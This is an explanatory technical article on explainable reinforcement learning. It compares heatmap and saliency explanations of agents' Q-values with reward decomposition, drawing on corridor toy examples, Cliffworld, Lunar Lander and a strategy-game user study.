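# Checking heatmap explanations of reinforcement learning values against reward decomposition

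## Reward bars, heatmaps and what it means for them to agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward. Such agents play video games, steer robot arms and set traffic lights. Most recent ones use neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network chose an action by reading its weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices.

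Many agents score each available action by the reward they predict will follow. Heatmaps and reward decomposition are two ways to explain that score. A heatmap often shows the agent's input, with the regions that influenced the score in bright colours. Reward decomposition splits the score into an amount for each kind of reward, such as fuel or a safe landing. Both describe the same number, so it should be possible to check one against the other, and researchers did most of the direct checking between 2019 and 2024. What such a check can show depends on exactly what the colours and amounts represent.

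### How an agent scores an action

At each time step, the agent receives a state (a description of its situation), picks an action and gets a reward, a single number that can be negative. The environment then moves to a new state. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) gives the example of Atari video games, where the state is the screen image, the actions are the joystick directions and buttons, and the reward is the change in the game score. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

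Later reward counts for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted future reward the agent predicts if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy and $r_t$ the reward that arrives $t$ steps after the first one. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over any randomness. The formula gives the true value for that policy, but the agent has only a network's estimate of it, which may be off. Under the greedy policy the agent always takes the action with the highest total Q-value.

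In a toy example, a corridor has six cells that hold, from left to right, an exit, nothing, the agent, nothing, a hazard and some gold. Doors lock behind the agent, so it cannot turn back. The reward is −2 for stepping onto the hazard, +10 for reaching the gold and +5 for reaching the exit, and the game ends at the gold or the exit. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent goes right, its rewards are 0, −2 and +10, for a discounted return of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3. If it goes left, it reaches the exit on the second step, for a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The greedy policy goes right because that return is higher.

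### Splitting the score by kind of reward

The numbers 6.3 and 4.5 show how strongly the agent prefers going right. They don't show that the preference involves accepting some damage for the sake of gold. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, make this complaint about ordinary Q-values, which give no insight into the costs and benefits behind a preference. Their remedy is reward decomposition. The designer names a set $C$ of reward components, such that the components add up to the full reward, and trains the agent to predict a separate Q-value for each one:

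$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

The equation for $Q$ follows from the equation for $R$ because a Q-value is an average of a discounted sum, and summing and averaging each component separately before adding them together gives the same total. In the corridor, the component Q-values of going right are 8.1 for gold, −1.8 for the hazard and 0 for the exit. Those of going left are 4.5 for the exit and 0 for the other two. The reward bars are a bar chart of these values. They show that going right gains 8.1 in gold, loses 1.8 to the hazard and gives up 4.5 at the exit, for a net advantage of 1.8.

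The component values add up to the total value only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Taking the best available value for each component separately would give 8.1 for gold (going right), 0 for the hazard (going left) and 4.5 for the exit (going left) in the corridor. These sum to 12.6, but no single route yields that total. Training methods for decomposed values therefore have to evaluate every component under the same policy.

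Earlier researchers had used reward decomposition to speed up learning; Anderson and colleagues credit Erwig and colleagues (2018) with the idea of using it for explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that somebody has to choose the reward components before the agent starts learning, whereas many other kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, work on an existing agent.

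### Four different things that look like a heatmap

Papers in this area contain at least four kinds of coloured picture, and readers who confuse them will draw the wrong conclusions. The table gives each one for the corridor.

| Heatmap | What one spot stands for | What its colour gives | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values over places | A place where the agent could be | The reward it can expect from there on | 5, 6.3, 7 and 10 for the four cells between exit and gold |
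| Q-map | An action | The Q-value of that action | 4.5 for left, 6.3 for right |
| Saliency map | A part of the input | How strongly that part affects an output | For the Q-value of "right": gold 8.1, hazard 1.8, exit 0 |
| Belief map | A future state and action | Predicted visits, discounted by delay | For "right": 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the three steps to the gold |

(The saliency figures suppose a network that predicts perfectly and a test that deletes one object at a time.)

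On the map of values over places, the hottest cell, at 10, is the one with the hazard in it. The agent receives the penalty on entering, so once it is there, the penalty is already in the past and the gold is one step away. The map is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the hot spot that the agent likes the hazard. Milani and colleagues mention a related map by Beyret and colleagues (2019), who broke a robot's task into subtasks and drew the Q-values for each as a heatmap over the environment.

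Q-maps come from robotics. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained networks that output one Q-value for each pixel of the camera image, where each pixel stands for an action, such as grasping at that point. They trained one Q-map for each reward component. A Q-map laid over the camera image looks much like a saliency map, but a bright pixel means that the network predicts a high return from grasping there. It doesn't show which parts of the image led to that prediction.

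The usual way to make a saliency map is to disturb part of the input and measure how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred a small region of the game screen, ran the network again and recorded half the squared change in its estimate of future reward, $\frac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$, where $V$ and $V'$ are the estimates for the original and blurred screens. They repeated this across the screen, and made a separate map for the choice of action.

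Squaring makes the map harder to compare with reward bars. In the corridor, the gold would score about 32.8 and the hazard 1.6. Both scores are positive, so the map no longer shows which object is bad, and a ratio of 4.5 to 1 between the bars becomes 20 to 1 between the colours. Li and colleagues kept the sign. They masked a whole object with the background colour and subtracted the Q-value without the object from the Q-value with it. A positive result marked a "good" object that gives the agent future reward, and a negative result marked a "bad" one. This was an early and explicit attempt to read reward off a heatmap, but it can mislead, because a wall that shielded the agent from the hazard would also come out as "good" even though no reward attaches to it.

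Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) introduced belief maps in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* to show what an agent expects an action to lead to. During training, the agent learned both its Q-values and the discounted number of times it would visit each future state and action. Multiplying each of these visit counts by the corresponding reward and summing the results gives back the Q-value.

### Why a heatmap of totals cannot give back the bars

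A heatmap of total Q-values can't replace the reward bars, however detailed it is, because summing the components loses information. In the corridor, the total of 6.3 is 8.1 from the prize minus 1.8 from the hazard. In another corridor, with no hazard and a prize of 7 on the second step, the total is also 6.3, so the two heatmaps would have the same colour in that spot. With three components, each spot gives one equation with its own three unknowns, so a heatmap with more spots still doesn't determine the components.

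A saliency map of the total has a related weakness. If an object raises predicted gold by 2 and worsens predicted damage by 2, deleting it doesn't change the total, so the object stays dark on the map even though two components depend on it. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by making one component saliency map per bar.

Yau and colleagues proved a similar result about the future an agent expects. In their example, a small chain of states, both opening actions are worth exactly 2 but lead to different places. The value of the starting state alone doesn't show which route the agent expects to take, so no method applied after training can be sure of recovering it, and one has to collect the information while the agent learns. They call their split by future state complementary to the split by reward, and one can do both. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*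 (2025) adds a split by when reward arrives. For going right in the corridor, that split is 0, −1.8 and 8.1. These numbers match the reward bars only because each kind of reward happens to arrive on a different step.

### The linking assumption

Reward bars show which reward the agent predicts, and a saliency map shows which part of the input the prediction depends on. Because they show different things, on their own they cannot contradict each other.

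A reward bar and its saliency map can both be correct even when they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the hazard bar for going right is −1.8, but the component saliency map for that bar is completely dark over the hazard and bright over the gold. If the hazard was one cell in front of the gold in every training corridor, the network could infer the hazard's position from the gold's, and its prediction would not depend on the hazard's pixels at all. If the hazard had always been in the same cell, the network might not need any pixels to predict it.

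Greydanus and colleagues saw something similar in a real agent that plays Pong, a simple tennis game. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, almost all the saliency was on the paddle and very little was on the ball, even though points in Pong depend on where the ball goes. They suggested that the agent needs little information about the ball and the opponent from any single frame because both move fully deterministically in this version of the game.

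The two explanations therefore conflict only given a linking assumption about what one should look like given the other. For the corridor, the assumption could be that the hazard component should depend on the hazard's pixels. This assumption is as much about the environment and the training as about the network, and it needs to be justified. Probably the best way to justify it is to place hazards at random, independently of everything else on the screen. A network that predicts the damage well can then only get the information from the hazard's pixels. If the hazard is dark on the component saliency map, either the map is wrong or the network has not learned what its bar suggests.

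Most published readings of saliency maps leave this premise unstated. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only 3 of those claims came with further experimental evidence. They recommend that each claim state which concept is salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from that representation. Researchers can then change the game to test whether the implication holds. The same method works for reward bars, with a component Q-value in place of the behaviour.

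### Faithful, accurate, convincing

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the trained network computes, even if the network's predictions are wrong. A Q-value is accurate if it equals the reward the agent's policy would actually collect. In the corridor, suppose the network has learned to overrate the hazard and predicts −5 for it instead of −1.8. Its total for going right is then 3.1, which is below the 4.5 for going left, so the agent goes left. A bar of −5 is inaccurate but faithful, and it explains this choice. Correcting the bar to −1.8 would make going right look better, so the bars would no longer explain why the agent went left.

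Anderson and colleagues found a case of this in an agent that played a small strategy game. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly units, often even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet its greedy policy never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. They traced the "paranoia" to the training method, which learns from the agent's exploratory moves as well as its deliberate ones. The bars correctly showed the network's predictions, but those predictions were wrong about the greedy policy. Yau and colleagues list more reasons why learned Q-values can differ from what a simulation of the agent produces, including chance in the environment, differences between training and test conditions, biases in the learning method, and training on stored past experience.

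Therefore, one cannot test faithfulness by checking whether an explanation matches the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation method for language software has to work for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. They also warn against assuming faithfulness when a system is interpretable "by design". This warning applies to reward bars, which are more or less automatically faithful in one narrow respect, since the agent picks its action by adding up those numbers. But each bar is the output of a neural network, and the label "hazard" does not show what that network responds to. Component saliency maps are meant to show this.

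Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish how convincing an explanation is, which they call plausibility, from how faithfully it describes the system's reasoning. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary heatmap over text that highlights random meaningful words when the system's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this heatmap than without it, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the heatmap would always misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

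To interpret a saliency map for a game-playing agent, the viewer must assume how the highlighted features relate to the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL means explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out an agent's goal from different explanations. They argue that a saliency map can help only if the features a person thinks matter for a given goal are the ones the network relies on for it. Otherwise, even a perfectly faithful map will mislead.

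### How researchers usually evaluate these explanations

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) is the newest overview of the field and covers papers up to 2024. Among methods that explain a single action, it lists 32 works on saliency maps and only 10 on expected reward, 8 of which use reward decomposition. Of the 238 surveyed papers that fall squarely within the field, 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method, and the same number report a study with human users. The share with user studies has hardly changed over the years. Milani and colleagues counted 12 out of 49 (24%) in 2022, and Towers and colleagues cite a later count of 16 out of 74 (22%).

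The user studies that do exist often measure the wrong thing. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that researchers routinely ask participants how confident they feel or how well they understood, which measures their opinions of an explanation rather than whether it helped. They want tasks with observable results, such as finding a fault in an agent. Milani and colleagues had already written that an explanation must be useful and accurate about the agent's behaviour, as well as seem useful to people.

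The standard test of faithfulness involves no people. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes removing the features that the explanation marks as important, letting the agent act, and recording how far its performance falls. For the same number of removed pixels, a larger fall counts as higher fidelity. The opposite test removes the unimportant features and checks whether performance changes little or not at all. Some researchers also use an explanation to retrain the agent and see whether it improves.

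Atrey and colleagues describe a known problem with removal tests. The game could never have produced an image with a blurred or masked patch, so the network's output on that image may not mean much. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results vary between tasks and models.

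The removal test has a further drawback for comparison with reward bars, because it measures only overall performance. If erasing the hazard's pixels makes an agent in the corridor do worse, those pixels mattered, but they may have mattered through the gold component, as a clue to where the gold is. If the agent has decomposed rewards, one can erase the same pixels and measure the change in each component Q-value separately.

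## Grid world and lunar lander: checking the reward breakdown itself

Erasing the hazard's pixels and watching the hazard bar tests a heatmap only if the bar correctly shows the damage the agent will take. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from an error in either the heatmap or the bar. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) found that one well-known training method gets the bars badly wrong in a grid world small enough to calculate the correct bars exactly. They then used the bars to find faults in a lunar landing game.

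### Which next action the bars assume

The three methods they compared all keep one estimate per reward component and correct it after every step. When action $a$ in state $s$ has brought a reward $r_c$ for each component $c$ and led to state $s'$, each estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next:

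$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The methods differ only in $a'$, the next action used in the target. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) uses the best action for each component alone. Decomposed SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random during learning. Decomposed Q-learning uses the action with the highest total value across all components, which is the action the greedy policy would take.

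In the corridor with the gold, the hazard and the exit, all three methods give the same bars, because the doors lock behind the agent and leave it no choice after the first step. With the doors unlocked, the methods give different bars. The table shows the bars for going right from the starting cell. The SARSA row is calculated assuming the agent moves the wrong way one time in ten while it learns.

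| Method | Next action in the target | Gold | Hazard | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for this component | 8.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the exploring agent takes | 7.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Decomposed Q-learning | Best for the sum | 8.1 | −1.8 | 0 | 6.3 |

Each of HRA's bars is based on a different route. One continues to the gold, one goes back to the exit, and one never crosses the hazard. In the starting cell, HRA's totals are 11.7 for right and 11.1 for left, so the agent goes right. In the next cell, they are 10.3 for right and 11.3 for left, so it turns back. It walks back and forth between the two cells forever and collects nothing.

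Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already reported that separate Q-learning for each component leads to worse behaviour overall, while separate SARSA does not. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knew that HRA's summed values generally differ from the optimal ones. They wanted values that a network could learn quickly, and their agent beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man. The trade-off was fair for their purpose but is a bad one for explanation.

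Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the fault to the order of two operations. HRA adds up the best values for each component, where it should take the best of the added-up values:

$$\sum_{c} \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

The left side is larger whenever the components disagree about the best action. HRA therefore overrates states that keep every option open, and an agent can get stuck in such a state, which Laroche and colleagues call an attractor. In one of their examples, the agent stands next to a wall with a fruit in each of the other three directions, and for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1 it walks into the wall indefinitely. In Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit and ghosts, their HRA-style agent with a discount factor of 0.9 went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close.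 With the same discount factor, an agent that used the overall greedy action in its targets played almost optimally.

Decomposed SARSA has a milder problem. Its bars all describe one policy, but that policy includes the random moves. The hazard bar is −1.9 instead of −1.8 because the exploring agent sometimes steps back off the hazard and then has to cross it again. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs good values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those only by trying them. The strategy-game agent makes the same error on a larger scale when it overestimates the risk of hitting its allies, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to exploratory moves.

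Checking only whether the bars add up would reveal none of these faults. HRA passes that check because its total is defined as the sum of its components. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained every component assuming that all future moves are random. Those bars sum exactly to the true Q-values of a random agent, and they gave HRA its best scores in a fruit-collecting game. But as an explanation, they describe what would happen if the agent moved at random in the future, which the trained agent doesn't do.

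### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues took the update rule for decomposed Q-learning from earlier work on cooperating agents and proved that it converges, which the earlier work had not done. The sum of the components converges to the optimal Q-value with probability 1. Each component converges to the amount of its type of reward that the optimal policy collects.

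The result for the total follows from the standard theory, because the component updates add up to an ordinary Q-learning update. Laroche and colleagues had already proved something similar. The result for the components is new, and it is the one that matters for explanation. Standard proofs rely on each update shrinking the distance to a fixed answer. A component's update lacks this property early in learning, because the greedy action can still change, and the right answer for the component changes with it. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component's update gains this property after a finite number of updates.

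The theorem requires a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The agent must also try every entry infinitely often, with learning rates that fall at a suitable pace. Nearly all agents that anyone would want a heatmap for, including the Q-map robots of Lu and colleagues, use neural networks instead of tables, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) note in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that most combinations of Q-learning with such approximations have no general guarantee even for the total. Ties are also a problem. If the exit in the corridor gave a reward of 7, left and right would both be worth 6.3 in the locked version, and any earlier state would have two correct breakdowns, one with gold and damage in it and one with only the exit.

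Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, also use the overall greedy action for every component. They conclude that a single component's value does not represent the expected return from that component's rewards, and that the values become meaningful only when added back together. Their reason is that a component does not solve its own Q-learning Bellman equation, under which a value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That is correct, since the gold bar doesn't show the most gold the agent could get. But it can still show the gold the agent will get on the route it prefers overall, and the 2019 theorem establishes this for plain decomposed Q-learning. The warning matters more in the middle of training, when a component can mix estimates left over from several earlier greedy policies.

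### Cliffworld and the phantom gold

Cliffworld is a grid whose cells can contain a cliff (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster, or one of two treasures (+1 and +15). Juozapaitis and colleagues give the monster's reward as −20 in their text but −2 in the caption of their map, so the correct value is unclear. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best route goes around and along a range of cliffs to the +15 treasure.

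At successive points in training, they took each agent's current greedy policy and used the known rules of the grid to calculate its exact component Q-values. They then measured the average absolute difference between the learned values and the exact ones. Because the exact values are for the agent's own policy, an agent that plays badly can still score well if its learned values correctly predict the rewards its play will earn.

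Decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA ended with almost no deviation, and both learned the best route. HRA's deviation stayed large and it never learned to play well, which is strong evidence against it. The good result for the other two methods is more limited, because each component's network was linear and its input only marked the agent's cell. Such a network is effectively a table, so the test confirms the theorem roughly where it already applied and provides little evidence about a network that reads a game screen. The test also doesn't separate decomposed Q-learning from decomposed SARSA, whose exploration error was evidently too small to matter here, with only one move in ten chosen at random by the end. An average over the whole grid can also hide a wrong bar in a particular cell.

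HRA's error is visible in cell (3,4), directly below the treasure, where the agent should go up. The HRA agent instead goes right, hits the wall and stays where it is until the episode runs out. Its treasure bars are similar for all the actions because the agent could still take the treasure after bumping into the wall. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting barely lowers the treasure's value, from 15 to 14.85 after one step. HRA also predicts gold for every action except going up, because only going up ends the episode. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still fetch the gold by the cliffs.

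Those bars for gold are faithful to the network's computation but inaccurate as predictions, because the agent never collects any gold. A heatmap for the gold component that highlighted the distant gold would match the bars perfectly, but the match would be evidence only about the network's computation, not about what the agent would collect.

### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of bars from the other. They call the result the reward difference explanation:

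$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

In the original corridor with locked doors, the differences between going right and going left are +8.1 for gold, −1.8 for the hazard and −4.5 for the exit.

With ten or more components, a reader may want only the differences that settle the matter. The minimal sufficient explanation has a positive and a negative part. First one adds up all the disadvantages of the preferred action:

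$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$. In the corridor $d$ is 1.8 + 4.5 = 6.3, and gold alone is enough, because 8.1 is more than 6.3. The negative part shows why every advantage in that set is needed. One takes the sum of the set without its smallest member,

$$v = \sum_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

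where $\mathrm{MSX}^+$ is the positive part, and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than $v$. With gold as the only member, $v$ is 0, so either disadvantage would do. The rule prefers the larger one, which is the exit. The minimal sufficient explanation is therefore that the gold outweighs the lost exit.

The explanation no longer includes the hazard, although the agent does expect to be hurt. This is fine for a person who wants a short answer, but it makes the explanation unsuitable for checking a heatmap, because a viewer who sees the hazard lit up and finds no hazard in the explanation might take this for a contradiction. The full difference can also mislead, because anything that contributes equally to both actions cancels. If going left also led over a hazard on the second step, the hazard difference would be zero, while a saliency map for the Q-value of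 "right" could still correctly show the hazard as bright. One should compare differences between bars with a heatmap of the difference between the two Q-values.

Lin and colleagues extended both explanations to agents that don't simply add the components. Their agent predicts future totals of quantities that people understand, such as engine use or change in altitude, and a second network $C$ turns these predictions into a Q-value. To explain a preference, they move in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the preferred one. The average slope of $C$ with respect to prediction $i$ along the way is that prediction's weight, $\theta_i$. Multiplying the difference in each prediction by its weight and adding the results gives exactly the gap between the two Q-values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound. An explanation can be sound even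 if the predictions are wrong, so they also require the predictions to be accurate, since people will read them as forecasts.

### Lunar lander: penalties that came out positive

In Lunar Lander, the agent brings a rocket down on a landing pad by firing its main engine, its left or right engine, or none. It gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also loses points for using fuel, with separate components for the main and side engines. The remaining components are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide the agent while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues split these into the rocket's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance to the pad and speed. The agents trained with decomposed Q-learning and SARSA learned to land reliably, while those trained with HRA got steadily worse.

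When the successful agents decided whether to fire the main engine near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. This is surprising, because one would expect the risk of a crash to decide the choice. The shaping rewards also made up most of the explanation at other decision points, and the rewards that define success hardly mattered. If the pad lights up on a heatmap of the total Q-value, this may therefore have more to do with the distance bonus than with the landing bonus.

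The HRA agent preferred to crash the lander. It did nothing when it should have fired an engine, and the reward difference explanation showed that doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Each component had learned separately that its penalties stop when the episode ends.

The researchers did not calculate exact values for this game, but they noticed that HRA gave huge positive values to components that can only subtract points, such as the speed penalty. These values must be wrong, because a discounted sum of negative numbers can't be positive under any policy. The researchers traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights, which can push a penalty's value slightly above zero early in training. That value then enters the next training targets, so the error grows. HRA probably makes this worse by always choosing the most favourable next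 action for each component.

This sign check needs no model of the game and no simulation, so it is a sensible first step before testing any heatmap against a set of bars. It catches only some errors, and would miss the phantom gold in Cliffworld because gold is allowed to be positive. It also requires being sure of the sign. If a version of the game rewards the rocket for slowing down as well as penalizing it for speed, the speed component can be positive. Fuel and crashes are safer choices. A one-time crash penalty of 100 also sets a lower limit, so any crash value outside the range from −100 to 0 is an error.

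### Agents with a separate policy network

Decomposed Q-learning has to compare all available actions, which is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as engine thrust. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose the action and another, the critic, to estimate its Q-value. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) gave the critic one output per reward component and trained all the outputs on the same next action, drawn from the actor. Their version of soft actor-critic, a standard method, needs an extra bar for the reward the actor gets for keeping its choices varied.

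Soft actor-critic normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower value separately for each component would repeat HRA's mistake with minimums instead of maximums, since the bars could come from two different networks. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. They also needed a technique to stop one component's errors from dominating training. With both changes, the agents performed about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic across eight simulated control tasks.

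An accurate total does not guarantee accurate bars, as their simpler version's failure in Ant shows. The simulated walking robot in this task seldom falls, so the network had few examples of an episode ending and made large errors in its component values when one did. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary agent was less affected because opposite components, such as progress and the penalty for movement, partly cancel in the total. Errors in the bars can cancel in the same way. If an agent in the corridor overestimates both the gold and the hazard's damage by 3, its total is right but both bars are wrong.

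They also checked accuracy without exact values by letting the agent act, recording the discounted reward it collected for each component, and comparing that with the predictions. In Lunar Lander, most components matched well, but the landing component's predictions were inaccurate at the end. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. The network's input didn't show how long the agent had been waiting, so its prediction stayed flat while the actual discounted return rose.

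MacGlashan and colleagues then added an input that counts the time since the rocket stopped moving. To measure its effect, they trained two new models on 2,000 recorded flights to predict only the landing return, one with the extra input and one without. Over the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings, the typical error (root mean square) was 5.61 without the input and 1.05 with it, and the correlation with the real return rose from 0.521 to 0.996. This convincingly shows that the missing input caused the errors. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the original agent's bars, because the new models learned directly from recorded returns and were tested only on successful landings. Recorded flights also cover only the actions the agent took, so checking the bar for a rejected action would require forcing that action and then letting the agent carry on.

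The sign problem appeared again in this work. Once the agent had learned to land, its crash predictions tended to drift back and forth across zero, especially when the researchers made its store of past experience small. They capped the training targets at zero and added a penalty for positive predictions. These changes made the crash bar easier to read but did not make the agent fly better. However, a bar that training has forced below zero can no longer fail the sign check, even if its size is wrong.

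A bar can also be accurate and irrelevant. MacGlashan and colleagues define the influence of a component $i$ as the change in the slope of the total when one removes it:

$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \rVert$$

Here $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$. A component has almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action, even if that value is large. By this measure, angle, position and speed kept a large influence in Lunar Lander throughout training. This result, from a different agent and method, supports the 2019 finding about shaping rewards.

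They tested one such reading by changing the reward. In a hard walking task, the penalty for falling had most of the influence early on, and the agent tended to stand still. When they started training with that penalty close to zero and raised it gradually, the agent made more progress. This is better evidence than the picture alone, because the breakdown had implied this result and the experiment could have come out otherwise.

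### The designer's choice of components

All these checks take the list of components as given. Van Seijen and colleagues remark that one can split a reward function in infinitely many ways, and accuracy is no reason to prefer one over another. In the corridor, a designer could combine gold and hazard into a single component called "right-hand side", with a value of 6.3. Its bar would be additive and accurate but useless for checking whether a heatmap is right about the hazard. Fatemi and Tavakoli split rewards by size, putting small, medium and large amounts in separate components. This can help an agent learn, but the components need not correspond to anything visible on the screen.

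*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to choose how to split the reward into components. The model receives the reward function's code and a short description of the system, then returns new code that outputs each component separately, with a name for each. It is easy to check that the components sum to the old reward by running both versions. No similar calculation shows whether the names fit, which matters because a person would use them to decide where a heatmap should be bright.

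Splitting the reward into more components allows more precise tests of a heatmap. In the fruit-collecting game, van Seijen and colleagues used ten components, one for each place where a fruit could be. Each bar therefore corresponds to one spot on the grid, and its heatmap can be checked against that spot. A single "fruit" component would not show which fruits the agent expected to collect. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also splits each component by time. But even the finest split gives no bar to an object that carries no reward. A key that opens the way to the gold adds to the gold bar, so a heatmap that highlights the key is not wrong just because the key has no component of its own.

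A designer can also choose each component's input. Van Seijen and colleagues gave the component for each fruit only the agent's position and the presence of that fruit, and the agent learned much better. A heatmap for such a component can't highlight any other fruit, because the other fruits aren't in its input, so its agreement with the bar is automatic and proves nothing. The restriction also makes the bar less reliable. Laroche and colleagues point out that a component given only part of the state can't determine which action is best overall, and that convergence to the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed.

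## A strategy game: a heatmap for every reward bar

In the fruit-collecting game, if a component receives only one fruit as input, its heatmap cannot highlight another. Anderson and colleagues gave every component the whole game state, so a bar could depend on any object in the game. In a 2019 study with 124 participants, they tested whether reward bars and component saliency maps for the same agent helped people understand it.

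### Six rewards and six networks

Anderson and colleagues wrote their own game so that every decision would have only four options. The agent controls a tank at the centre of a map, with forts, towns, cities and enemy tanks in the four quadrants around it. At each decision, it must attack one quadrant. It gains points when enemies are damaged or destroyed and loses points when it or its allies are. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it dies.

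The six reward components are one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities). With four possible attacks, each decision has 24 bars. A separate neural network predicts each component from seven grids of 40 × 40 pixels. Five grids mark the positions of tanks, small forts, big forts, towns and cities; one holds the health of each object; and one marks friends and enemies. The researchers trained the networks with decomposed SARSA over 30,000 games, using a discount factor of 0.9.

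Giving each bar its own network makes it easier to check heatmaps against bars. The networks share no weights, so the heatmap for one bar describes only one network. However, no reward component covers tanks, even though the agent can attack enemy tanks and those tanks can attack its allies, so nobody can say in advance which bar should depend on a tank.

### How to compute one map

To make a map for one bar, the researchers edit one object at a time and run that component's network again. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of the study, give the formula. If $s$ is the current state and $s'_u$ is the same state with object $u$ edited, the saliency of the object is

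$$\Delta_u = \lvert\, Q_c(s'_u,a) - Q_c(s,a) \,\rvert$$

The program paints this value over the pixels that the object occupies and leaves the rest of the map at zero. There are five kinds of edit, and each produces its own map:

- remove a tank
- turn a friend into an enemy, or the reverse
- turn a big object into a small one, or the reverse
- turn a city into a fort, or the reverse
- raise and lower an object's health by 30%, and keep the larger of the two changes

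Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bar for damage to friendly forts is −60 when the agent attacks an enemy fort. Changing the target to a friendly fort moves the bar to −160, and changing a friendly fort elsewhere on the map to an enemy moves it to −20. The friend/enemy map has a value of 100 over the target and 40 over the other fort. The first edit increased the expected damage and the second reduced it, but the map shows both as bright patches, without the direction of the change. Signed changes in the six components would also add up to the change in the total Q-value, whereas the absolute values generally don't.

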